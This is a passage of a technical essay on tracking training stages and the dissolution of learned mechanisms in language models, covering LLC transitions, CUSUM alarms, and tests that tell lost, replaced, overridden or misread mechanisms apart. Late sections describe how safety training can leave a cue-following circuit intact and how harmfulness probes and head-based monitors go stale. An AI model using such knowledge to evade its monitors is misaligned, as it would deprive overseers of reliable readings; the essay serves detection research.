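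$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

plus terms that stop growing with $n$, one of which depends on how much weight the prior gave the region. $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the LLC term only with its logarithm. With few examples, the posterior can therefore prefer a simple region that fits worse, and with many it prefers the better fit.

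Suppose region A's loss is 0.001 nats higher than region B's, and region B's LLC is 10 higher than region A's. If the multiplicities are equal and the remaining terms cancel, B overtakes A when $0.001n = 10\log n$.

| Examples, $n$ | Penalty on A for its loss | Penalty on B for its LLC | Favoured region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50.0 | 108.2 | A, by 58.2 |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 115.1 | A, by 15.1 |
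| 116,700 | 116.7 | 116.7 | Neither |
| 130,000 | 130.0 | 117.8 | B, by 12.2 |
| 200,000 | 200.0 | 122.1 | B, by 77.9 |

Region B becomes more probable than region A near 117,000 examples. The change is quick, with the odds going from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B within about 10,000 examples, but its timing is less certain. If the neglected terms favour A by 10, the crossing moves to about 128,000.

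Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory on a network with 18 weights that represents six features in two dimensions. Its solutions are regular polygons, with one corner per represented feature. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The posterior jumped between polygons as the theory predicts, and ordinary training passed through the same shapes, with the estimated LLC rising each time the loss dropped. Chen and colleagues propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each such jump in ordinary training. The evidence is good for this network, but language models also go through stages in which the LLC falls, and Hoogland and colleagues say those still lack a full theoretical account.

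### What counts as an example

In the formula, every example keeps its full influence permanently. Training comes closest to this when it never repeats data, because the number of examples seen so far is then a natural substitute for $n$. Hoogland and colleagues' language model saw 5 million texts once each, in batches of 100, so the crossing in the table would correspond to about step 1,170.

When a model trains at a constant learning rate, earlier examples gradually lose their influence. In the one-weight bowl with curvature 1, a rate of 0.1 leaves the weight with a variance of 0.053 however long the run lasts. A Bayesian posterior over that weight has variance $1/n$ after $n$ examples, so it is equally wide after 19 examples. At a rate of 0.01, the equivalent is 199 examples. Along steep directions, a constant-rate run therefore behaves as if $n$ had stopped growing, while it keeps learning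 along flat ones. Lowering the rate raises the equivalent $n$, so an annealed fork might cross a transition that the main run has not reached. This is only a toy argument, but it is a reason to date stages separately on the main run and on its forks.

A moving data distribution causes a different problem, and the weighting that Elliott and colleagues use for changing policies solves part of it. Each example is weighted by its probability under the target distribution, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. The formula then describes one fixed target, though reweighted examples are worth less than fresh ones. Suppose a developer's mix was 10 per cent code and 90 per cent prose, and is now half of each. Old code gets a weight of 5 and old prose a weight of 0.56. By the usual rule of thumb for weighted samples, a million old examples are worth about 360,000 fresh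 ones. If the old mix contained no code, weighting could not make up for it.

A new mix also changes the losses. If it doubled the loss gap between regions A and B to 0.002, the crossing would move from 117,000 examples to about 55,000, and a run that had already seen 100,000 would be past it as soon as the mix changed. A stage record should therefore give both the tokens since the start of training and the tokens since the last change of mix.

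### Reading boundaries off the LLC curve

Hoogland and colleagues' procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate the LLC at many checkpoints. Most of their analysis used one every 100 steps.
2. Smooth the estimates by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with an adjustable smoothness.
3. Calculate the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. The logarithm compensates for the LLC changing more slowly as training goes on.
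4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero. Where the slope only comes close to zero, mark the point at which it is smallest, provided it is below a chosen tolerance.

| Stage | Steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | It came within 0.3 nats of the best prediction possible from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use word position and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
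| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attended more to the preceding token, while the LLC fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads completed the induction circuit |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing the researchers found significant |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each of which used a different random seed for the initial weights and the order of the data. In three of the runs, the rule divided the noisy fifth stage further. The learning rate was constant throughout, so every checkpoint was unannealed, like those on the main branch of a WSD run.

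Once someone has fixed the smoothing, tolerance and checkpoint spacing, applying the rule takes no further judgement, but the boundaries still depend on those choices. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same model in *Embryology of a Language Model* and put the ends of the third and fourth stages at steps 9,000 and 17,500. They also found that the model handles a group of space and newline tokens differently from other tokens, which the earlier analysis had missed. These tokens began to separate from the others during the second and third stages. So a repeatable list of stages can still leave out much of what happened during them.

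On an open trajectory, the rule has no later plateau to mark the end of the current stage. The problem is worst where the curve slows without stopping, because a slowdown counts as a boundary only if the slope is at its smallest there, and nobody can know that until the LLC speeds up again. The smoothed curve is also least reliable at its newest end, where it has checkpoints on only one side, so a boundary found there may move or vanish as new checkpoints arrive.

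Log time also needs a starting point. Suppose the LLC rises by 1 every 1,000 steps around step 1,000,000. Counting from the start of training, the slope in log time is 1,000. If the analyst counts from step 990,000 instead, because the data mix changed there, the slope is 10. With a tolerance of 50, only the later starting point makes this stretch a plateau. Smoothing in log time can also hide a stage late in training. A window of 0.1 covers about 100 steps at step 1,000 but about 100,000 steps at step 1,000,000, which is fifty times the length of LM3 and enough to erase a stage that short. For a long run, it is safer to measure change over a fixed number of steps and use log time only for the early part of training.

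### Are there stages to find?

The best evidence for discrete stages comes from early pretraining. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 model instances with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including two architectures that are not transformers. At each checkpoint they tested how well three quantities predicted the probability a model gave to a word: the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. In the first phase, overall frequency became a better predictor. In the second, it became a worse one, and frequency after the previous four words became the main predictor. In the third, these changes began to level off.

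Every model went through the phases in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models went through them earlier than smaller ones, while in a GPT-2 family the larger model did so later. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) also reports three transitions that recur across models with different data and architectures, based on internal states, task performance and similarity to brain activity. Neither result helps much with a model that has been training for a year. Michaelov and colleagues' own models passed through all three phases within 4,000 steps, so nearly all of a long run would be phase three.

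Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, interpret development as continuous. They studied how models distinguish roles such as the place that would follow "delivered the package to the" and the tool that would follow "delivered the package with the". For each role, they tracked the share of the computation carried by the most important components, fitted a line with one bend, and treated the bend as the candidate transition. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, the estimated bend for expressions of time was at step 5,000, with a confidence interval from step 128 to step 114,000.

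They take such wide intervals as ruling out discrete transitions. The intervals do show that one bend describes the curve badly, but several sharp changes or noise would have the same effect. For the tool role, the estimate of step 50,000 lies outside its own interval of 128 to 10,000, so the fit was unstable. Faithfulness, the share of the model's accuracy that the circuit recovers on its own, also changed far less smoothly than the circuit's structure. For the role of the person who benefits from an action, it spiked at step 50,000, dropped sharply and partly recovered. An analyst would therefore have seen slow refinement in the circuit's structure but abrupt changes in its function.

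Averaging can hide sharp changes too. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tested whether models choose the right verb in phrases like "the athlete near the bikes is". Accuracy averaged over all the sentences rose slowly, particularly in the smaller models. But the models first chose "is" almost everywhere, because it is the more common word. Then, between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy jumped on plural subjects and fell sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural noun, and these changes partly cancelled in the average. Michaelov and Arnett conclude that learning here is a sequence of hidden breakthroughs rather than a sudden or gradual process. The study is exploratory and covers one grammatical rule in models of up to 410 million weights, but it takes little work to keep separate scores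 for each type of item in a probe set and look for boundaries in those.

### Raising an alarm without hindsight

Sequential change detection tests each reading as it arrives, using only the readings before it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes the two standard measures of such a test, as applied to finding where a model's answer starts to go wrong. The average run length to false alarm is the average number of readings before an alarm goes off when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of readings between a real change and the alarm.

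A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent still produces many false alarms when a model is checked often. A developer who checks a model every five hours makes 1,752 checks a year, which gives about 18 false alarms a year for each metric. With 50 metrics, there would be more than two a day.

A cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, does better by adding up small deviations:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

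Here $z_t$ is how far the new reading lies above its baseline average, in standard deviations of the baseline readings. The allowance $k$ is usually half the smallest shift worth detecting. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it passes a limit. The example readings below use $k = 0.5$ and a limit of 5.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
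| $z_t$ | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The alarm goes off at reading 8, although no single reading reaches 2.33, the limit for a 1 per cent test. The sum was last zero at reading 1, so the best estimate is that the change began at reading 2.

For independent, normally distributed readings, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 930 readings and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10. Testing each reading separately at the 1 per cent level takes about 11 readings to detect the same shift. With one check every five hours, CUSUM would reduce false alarms from 17 a year to about two, and either method would take roughly two days to detect the shift. Detecting falls as well as rises requires a second sum and doubles the false alarms.

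Real checkpoints break the assumptions behind change-detection rules. A metric that normally drifts will trigger false alarms, so the analyst should give the rule the metric's change over a fixed gap instead of its raw level. Readings also overlap when each one covers several checkpoints. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves a safe alarm threshold for this case. The threshold and the detection delay both grow in proportion to the length of the overlapping window, and the threshold also grows with the number of readings it has to cover. If a run has no end, no fixed threshold can therefore keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm small, and the analyst can only choose how often false alarms should happen.

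Detection rules have performed worse on real training runs than the formulas suggest. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested CUSUM and two similar rules on networks that learn without labels and whose internal representations deteriorate partway through training. Even the best combinations of rule and signal, chosen after the results were known, gave an alarm within ten epochs in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also gave false alarms in some healthy runs. The training loss did not help because it kept improving throughout the decline.

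*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports more success with detection. The researchers forked a 600-million-weight language model and damaged some of the branches, for instance by duplicating data or raising the learning rate. A two-sided alarm on the effective number of directions in the last layer's activations caught every kind of damage within 60 steps, while a conventional one-sided alarm missed the duplicated data. But the two-sided alarm also went off on every healthy branch they held out, despite limits of 12 to 20 standard deviations. They had measured the standard deviation within single branches, which left out the larger differences between healthy branches with different random seeds. Measuring each branch relative to the fork removed only one of the three false alarms.

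This is a reason not to set limits from one quiet stretch of a single run. Several short continuations from the same checkpoint give a more realistic spread. The limits also need resetting whenever the training recipe changes. In Howe's experiments on small networks that generalise long after memorising, the monitors with the fewest false alarms on ordinary runs failed worst once an intervention changed the training conditions.

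### Forecasting a jump

Howe also tried to predict the onset of induction before it happened, using 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language full of repeated sequences. The models had identical settings but different seeds. The prediction was based on how strongly first-layer heads attended to the preceding token, which is the first half of the induction circuit. A head's score of 0.10 on this measure served as the warning that induction was about to begin.

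The jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm. Runs with earlier alarms almost always had earlier jumps (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ordered the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it effectively detected the jump as it happened. Howe then froze the rule, published it and tested it on new runs. A 300-step forecast window contained the jump in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a new language.

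To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could never learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe then built a language in which attending to the preceding token is useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all 10 models that could not learn induction. Requiring some improvement in copying at the same check removed these errors. The corrected alarm did not go off in any of the 33 runs where the model could not learn induction, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

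The fixed delay of 975 steps between the alarm and the jump failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which made the delay 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at about 84 per cent of the time to the jump, so Howe now estimates the jump's step by multiplying the alarm's step number by 1.19. A window based on this rule contained the jump in all five runs at a new learning rate.

That rule also requires choosing a step from which to start counting. Suppose a developer adds new material at step 1,000,000 and the alarm for a related ability goes off 10,000 steps later. The forecast jump is about 192,000 steps after the alarm if steps are counted from the start of training, but 1,900 steps after it if they are counted from when the new material was added. Howe did not test this case, which would come up regularly in an open-ended run.

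*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) supports the idea that a precursor can predict when a jump will occur. It used one attention score at step 512 to predict the timing of a capability in six cases, with a median error of 12.8 per cent, and presents this as a counterexample to work that treats the timing as random. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* finds that whether an ability appears in a Pythia model of a given size depends heavily on the random seed. Both can be right if the seed determines when the precursor forms and the precursor then predicts when the capability appears.

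All this works only for abilities with a known precursor, and Howe says that most abilities of concern have none on record. A frontier developer also has only one run and no blocked copies to calibrate against. Howe suggests that developers build a library of blocked runs, which seems feasible at small scale but expensive at larger scales.

### A provisional stage

An analyst can still use stages for a live model if they treat each one as provisional. A stage opens when a named metric, measured on a fixed probe set with fixed settings, triggers an alarm rule the analyst wrote beforehand. It closes when the metric's rate of change over a fixed gap returns to its earlier range and stays there for a stated number of readings. The analyst leaves the end date blank until then.

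Howe's false alarms are a reason to require a second signal of a different kind before declaring that a stage has begun, such as a behavioural score alongside an internal one. If the two metrics were independent, requiring both 1 per cent tests to fail at the same check would reduce 17 false alarms a year to one every five or six years. The real gain is smaller because fluctuations in a checkpoint affect both metrics.

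The entry for a stage should record the rule, the learning rate, the data mix and a range for when the stage began, from the last time the sum was zero to the alarm. The stage's name should describe the measurement, such as "LLC falling", and not a function that only later checkpoints can confirm. The entry can later be revised in four ways, and the old version should be kept each time.

- **Withdrawal**, if the change disappears when the analyst measures again with new seeds or on a few short continuations.
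- **A new date**, if extra checkpoints narrow the range for the start or a longer record moves it.
- **A split or a merger**, if separate scores for different types of item show two changes under one alarm, or one change under two.
- **A new name**, once an experiment such as deleting the components shows what they do.

With a reading every 100 steps and a shift of one standard deviation, the alarm for Hoogland and colleagues' third stage would have gone off around step 7,500, with an estimated start near step 6,500. The entry would have closed some time after step 8,500, well before the induction circuit that gives the stage its functional name had finished forming. Over a year of such entries, the share that the analyst later withdraws directly measures whether the limits are set well.

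## Detecting that a learned mechanism is dissolving

Dissolution is the loss, during continued training, of a mechanism that had formed. Analysts usually notice it through a detector, which is any measurement meant to show that a mechanism is present, such as the damage done by deleting a listed set of attention heads, a probe's score or a feature's strength. Sometimes a detector raises an alarm because the mechanism has weakened.

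A falling detector reading has four possible explanations, which four tests can separate. The model may have lost the function (loss). Other parts of the model may have taken it over (replacement). The mechanism may still work while something else cancels its effect on the output (override). Or the same parts may still do the job while the detector no longer reads them correctly (a stale detector).

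| Explanation | Score on the probe set | Deleting the recorded parts | Refitting the detector | Transplanting between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Falls | Does no more damage than deleting random parts | Finds nothing | Old parts restore the function |
| Replacement | Holds | Does no more damage than deleting random parts | Finds other parts | Shows which layers took over |
| Override | Falls | Still changes the output | Finds the mechanism where it was | Old versions of the other layers restore the function |
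| Stale detector | Holds | Still does damage | Restores the reading, in the same parts | Adds little |

### Running the tests

The probe-set score comes first because it takes the least work. Each type of item gets a separate score, as in Michaelov and Arnett's study of verbs.

Ablation, which means deleting parts and measuring the damage, shows whether the recorded parts still matter. The analyst compares the damage with that from deleting random sets of the same size, as in Wilam's study of OpenCoder. The random sets should also contain the same kinds of parts. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the same ratio of attention to feed-forward parts in its random sets. Using more random sets allows a stronger conclusion. If deleting the recorded parts does more damage than deleting any of 19 random sets, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. With Wilam's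 320 sets, it is 1 in 321.

Ablation can also understate what a component does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that later components adjust when an earlier one is removed, so some of the behaviour survives. During continuous training, a head's measured importance can therefore fall because a backup has formed, even though the head still does what it did before.

To refit a detector, the analyst trains it again on the new checkpoint's activations or searches the whole model again for the most important parts. A transplant copies weights or activations from one checkpoint into another to find where the network changed. If the two checkpoints don't fit together, however, the copying itself does damage. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this damage while testing whether two stages of post-training encode the carried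 digit in arithmetic differently. The researchers fed activations from the early layers of each model into the later layers of each, which gives four combinations, and used problems with different carries. They then repeated the transfer with activations from the same problem, so that only the checkpoint differed, and measured every effect relative to that. They found no sign that the encoding of the carry had changed, though they had only 15 suitable pairs of problems.

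### In-context learning that fades

The clearest case of a network losing a learned mechanism comes from small networks that learn to use examples in their input. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from the sequence, which is in-context learning. It could also memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters, because they never changed during training. To see which strategy the network used, the researchers tested it on sequences with the characters randomly relabelled 0 or 1. Only a network that read the labels from the sequence could score above 50 per cent.

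Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the ability had looked permanent. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

Deeper networks lost the ability about as quickly as shallower ones. It faded more slowly when there were more characters to learn, or when some characters were moderately more common than others. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the fading, at least up to a point. Natural text contains many rare items, so a language model might lose such an ability only slowly, but in a run with no planned end, slow fading still leads to loss.

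Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, identified what replaces in-context learning. They used a smaller network, with two layers of attention heads, and only two labelled examples per sequence. Late in training, the network used a hybrid strategy in which it remembered which label belonged to each character but relied on finding that label in the sequence. To measure the balance between the two strategies, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. If a character had the label 24 throughout training and the sequence now gives it 25, a network that learns from context answers 25, and one that uses the hybrid strategy answers 24.

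Transplanting layers between checkpoints showed where the change occurred. Giving every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training made almost no difference to behaviour from the point where the ability had formed. Holding the embedding and first layer fixed at one checkpoint's values, while the rest of the network continued to develop, stopped behaviour from changing after that checkpoint. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the preceding token to attending to the current token, while the second-layer heads, which are the induction heads, kept copying labels as before.

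Ablating the induction heads would be a poor detector because it would do great damage both before and after the switch. The measured damage would stay high while the network lost the ability to learn from its input. The first-layer heads' attention to the preceding token should be a better detector. Howe used a rise in the same score to forecast that induction was about to form.

The verdict also depends on how the analyst defines the function. If the function is to label characters as in training, a new strategy replaced the old one and nothing was lost, but if it is to use labels the network has never seen, the function is gone. Analysts should therefore write down exactly what the mechanism is supposed to do and test it on prompts where the likely substitutes would give different answers.

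### Abilities that come and go at a constant learning rate

The loss of a mechanism can also be temporary. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) trained small transformers on 11-bit strings. The network gives 12 outputs, each indicating whether the bits up to that position contain an odd number of ones, and a string counts as correct only if all 12 are correct. In one set of 16 runs, every network's accuracy rose above 80 per cent, later fell below 50 per cent, and then rose above 80 per cent again at least once. During these falls, which Ma calls retreats, the outputs covering more bits failed first, while those covering fewer bits stayed correct.

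The score makes retreats look more abrupt than they are. If the outputs failed independently, the score would fall from 80 to 50 per cent when the accuracy of each output dropped only from 98.2 to 94.4 per cent. New data cannot have caused the retreats, because each run used the same examples throughout. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) also describes retreats and recoveries on unchanged training data.

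Ma then tested whether the learning rate mattered, using 90 pairs of runs that were identical until the network first reached 80 per cent. From there, one run in each pair kept its learning rate constant, while the other's fell along a cosine curve towards 2 per cent of its starting value. The networks reached 80 per cent in 84 of the pairs.

| | Lowered-rate run retreated | Lowered-rate run did not |
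|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate run retreated | 24 | 32 |
| Constant-rate run did not | 5 | 23 |

Fifty-six of the constant-rate runs and 29 of the lowered-rate runs retreated. In 37 pairs, only one of the two runs retreated, and in 32 of those it was the constant-rate run. If the rate made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen less than once in 100,000 experiments. At the end of training, 79 of the lowered-rate runs had high accuracy, compared with 59 of the constant-rate runs. Most of the lowered-rate runs that retreated had recovered by then.

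In a WSD run, a language model gets no learning-rate cut until the constant-rate stretch ends. If its abilities behaved like the ones in Ma's networks, some would come and go on the main branch and settle only in the annealed forks. There are several reasons to doubt that the result carries over directly. Ma's networks had 27,000 weights and were trained repeatedly on the same 512 to 1,024 examples, whereas pretraining mostly uses new text. A convolutional network on the same task stayed accurate without any cut. Ma also lowered the rate as soon as the one ability appeared, but a developer's model acquires its abilities at many times and can't have a separate cut for each.

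Still, given this experiment, one low score on an unannealed checkpoint is not enough to conclude that an ability has gone for good. The analyst can measure several short continuations and, if possible, an annealed fork. If the fork has the ability and the raw checkpoint does not, the disappearance probably depends on the learning rate, although a long fork might have relearned the ability.

### Mechanisms that move to other parts

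Replacement seems to be common in language models. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject–verb agreement through ten training runs of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B. After "The key to the cabinet", for example, the model should prefer "is" to "are". Their main measure is the agreement gap $G$, the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They test any set of parts in two ways:

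$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

$G_{\text{avg}}$ is the gap with the parts' activations replaced by average values, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the gap with them replaced by the activations from the matching sentence, "The keys to the cabinet". $G_{\text{other}}$ is the gap when the intact model reads the matching sentence, still counting "is" as the right verb. The hand-built circuit for the finished Pythia-1B has 18 neurons and one head. The gap was 3.48 in the intact model, $G_{\text{avg}}$ was 0.76, $G_{\text{swap}}$ was −2.29 and $G_{\text{other}}$ was −3.48. The circuit is therefore 78 per cent necessary and 83 per cent sufficient.

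The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps. Their accuracy changed little afterwards, but the circuit kept changing. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number at first. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The neurons changed less. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject position they needed to reach 50 per cent on both measures. In Pythia-1B, the count was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were in the earlier set of 42, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Many had switched to feeding the new head. The counts are rough because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. However, the count rose sharply in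 two of the Pythia-410M runs when the training loss spiked, so a sudden rise could be a sign that something has disturbed the circuit.

Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 study of four tasks in Pythia models, in which the components of the circuits also changed during training. Ji and colleagues report a similar change in the circuit that closes brackets in Pythia-1B. Of three heads in layer 7, one contributed early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and the third was still helping at the final checkpoint. By step 32,000, deleting either of the first two improved the model's performance. An analyst who records only the size of a head's effect, not whether it helps or hurts, would miss this because a harmful head can look as important as a helpful one.

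Networks can also behave alike for a long time while differing internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 experiments on pairs of networks that were first trained differently and then trained on the same data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal differences lasted through 50,000 further updates. An internal difference between two releases is therefore weak evidence that either has lost anything.

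### Circuit distance and circuit stability

Chen and colleagues propose two numbers for tracking such changes. They treat a model as a graph in which the nodes are weight matrices and the edges are the connections between them. For each edge $e$, they replace the signal passing along it with the signal from a different input, and record how much the output changes. This is the edge's causal effect, $I_e$. Circuit distance adds up the changes in effect between two versions of the model, $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

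$$CD = \sum_e \left| I_e(\theta) - I_e(\theta') \right|$$

The result is then scaled so that different tasks are comparable. Circuit stability, which uses a single version of the model, is the average rank correlation between the edge effects measured on two random fifths of the task's data. If the ranking of edges depends heavily on which examples the analyst picked, the circuit is not yet settled.

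Chen and colleagues interpret distance and stability together. High distance with high stability means a settled mechanism has moved to other parts. Low distance with low stability means the same parts are still refining what they do. High distance with low stability means the mechanism is reorganising, and low distance with high stability means it has hardly changed.

Neither distance nor stability can replace a behavioural test. Suppose a circuit has three edges with effects 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the function moves to the second edge, the effects become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the distance is 1.4. If the function disappears, all three effects become zero, and the distance is only 1.0. Harmless relocation can therefore produce a larger distance than complete loss. Stability would probably fall after a loss, since the analyst would be ranking noise, but under Chen and colleagues' scheme the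 model would then count as reorganising. The distance also needs its own noise unit, because absolute differences never cancel and measurement noise therefore inflates it.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B for ten epochs and measured both numbers 20 times per epoch. Many components changed, even for a pronoun-gender task that the model already did with over 85 per cent accuracy. Attention components changed much more than feed-forward ones. This is compatible with the steady turnover of feed-forward neurons in OpenCoder, because Chen and colleagues count a whole feed-forward matrix as one component, so neurons can replace one another inside it without adding to the distance.

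They also tested the common practice of finding the circuit for a task and then training only its components. On an arithmetic task, this worked no better than training 800 random components. Accuracy improved substantially when they instead trained the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning, so the original circuit had evidently become outdated before fine-tuning finished.

### Mechanisms that survive an override

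Safety training may leave an unwanted mechanism in place. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studies models that give wrong answers because of a cue in the prompt, and a kind of training meant to stop this. After the training, the models made errors mostly on cues they had not trained on, and the cue-following circuit was still working. Intervening on the heads known to carry the cue corrected between 60 and 91 per cent of the remaining errors, about the same share as in the original model. The same intervention on random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent.

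Researchers copied blocks of layers from the trained model into the original to find out what the training had changed. For two of the training methods, copying either block before the circuit reproduced 49 to 73 per cent of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8 per cent. The training had mostly reduced what reached the circuit. An unfamiliar cue could still trigger the mechanism, so a detector that measured how often the model follows familiar cues would wrongly indicate that it had dissolved. The researchers copied only attention weights, so they could not locate the improvement from a method that also trains other weights.

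An override can also form during pretraining. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows models with 160 million weights as they learn to complete a sentence with the name it has not just repeated. Early in training, one set of heads copies the repeated name and makes the answers worse than chance. Later, a different set suppresses that name. The researchers chose each set once and tracked the same heads across checkpoints. In a model they trained, the copying heads were already harmful at the earliest checkpoint tested. In a publicly released model, those heads were harmful at first and later became useful. Reselecting the most helpful heads at every checkpoint would have made this reversal hard to see.

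A probe can help to show that a function survives in a model that is not using it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examined cases where a probe could read an answer from the activations but the model gave a different one. In Pythia-1.4B, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer corrected 1.9 per cent of these failures early in training and 66.8 per cent at the end. An equally large push in a wrong direction corrected 7.7 per cent at the end. The same test would be useful on a live model that has stopped doing something. If a small push restores most of the correct answers, the information is still there. The researchers warn that a successful push does not show that the model normally uses that direction, and that better probes could explain part of the increase in corrections.

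### Detectors that go out of date

A detector chosen on an early checkpoint can lose sensitivity, or even fall as the behavior it is meant to track rises. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also concerns models that give in to cues. At each of 15 checkpoints from five models, the researchers picked the head that attended most to the cue, and its attention had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the model gave in. When they picked the head once, on the base model, and kept it for 10 later checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47. Someone relying on the old head would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. The 0.96 correlation came mostly from the difference between base models and fine-tuned ones, so the measure may be less good at ordering checkpoints that are close together.

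Probes seem to last better. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a reasoning model and a chat model. On one test set, the probes' AUC (the probability of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text. On another, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

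This comparison with a text-only classifier matters for detecting dissolution. A probe that mostly recognises alarming words will work on every future version of the model, even one that no longer represents harmfulness, because the words stay the same. Analysts should track how far the probe's accuracy exceeds the text-only classifier's, since only that difference is evidence about the model.

When a probe fails on a later checkpoint, refitting it helps show whether the model has lost the function or the probe is just out of date. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), researchers moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. The transferred probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but failed on those about programming code and languages. Retraining the probes on the same features restored their full accuracy, so the larger model still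 had the information. The study compared models of different sizes, but the same check applies to two checkpoints of one model.

It also helps to know how robust the probe was to begin with. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes to the unmodified model on 1,600 statements from four datasets. It drops any layer whose probe has a training AUC below 0.95 and checks that the remaining probes generalise across the datasets before freezing them and applying them to fine-tuned versions. Without the generalisation check, a probe might fail on a new version only because the topic was unfamiliar.

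### Agreement in Pythia-1B through the four tests

Suppose an analyst follows Pythia-1B during training. At step 2,000 they record head 7 of layer 15 as the component that carries the subject's grammatical number. They measure the head's necessity at every released checkpoint, and by the last one its necessity has fallen almost to zero.

On a probe set of 192 sentence pairs, the model gets 190 right at step 2,000 and 182 at the end, while the average agreement gap rises from 3.21 to 3.48. The function is clearly not gone. The errors at the end come from sentences in which a nearby noun differs in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". This may be a small, real loss on one type of sentence, so the analyst should score that type separately.

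**Ablation.** Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, so the analyst can delete each one in turn and doesn't need random sets. Deleting head 7 of layer 15 now has no more effect than deleting most of the others. The recorded head has stopped contributing, which rules out a stale detector.

Rerunning the same search over all heads now puts head 7 of layer 13 first, with a necessity of 67 per cent and a sufficiency of 68 per cent. Other parts of the model have taken over the function. The detector would have lasted longer if the analyst had recorded neurons as well as heads, because 18 of the 21 neurons that mattered at step 18,000 still mattered at the end.

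**Transplant.** To test whether the change is easy to reverse, the analyst could delete the new head, copy the old head's weights back from step 2,000 and measure the gap. The old head would probably recover little of the function, because most of the relevant neurons now write to the new head. Yao and colleagues did not try this, and the first three tests already show whether the mechanism is dissolving.

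The analyst should then record a replacement, make the layer 13 head the new detector, and keep measuring the old one. If the new head's reading falls at the next release, the analyst will need to ask the same four questions.

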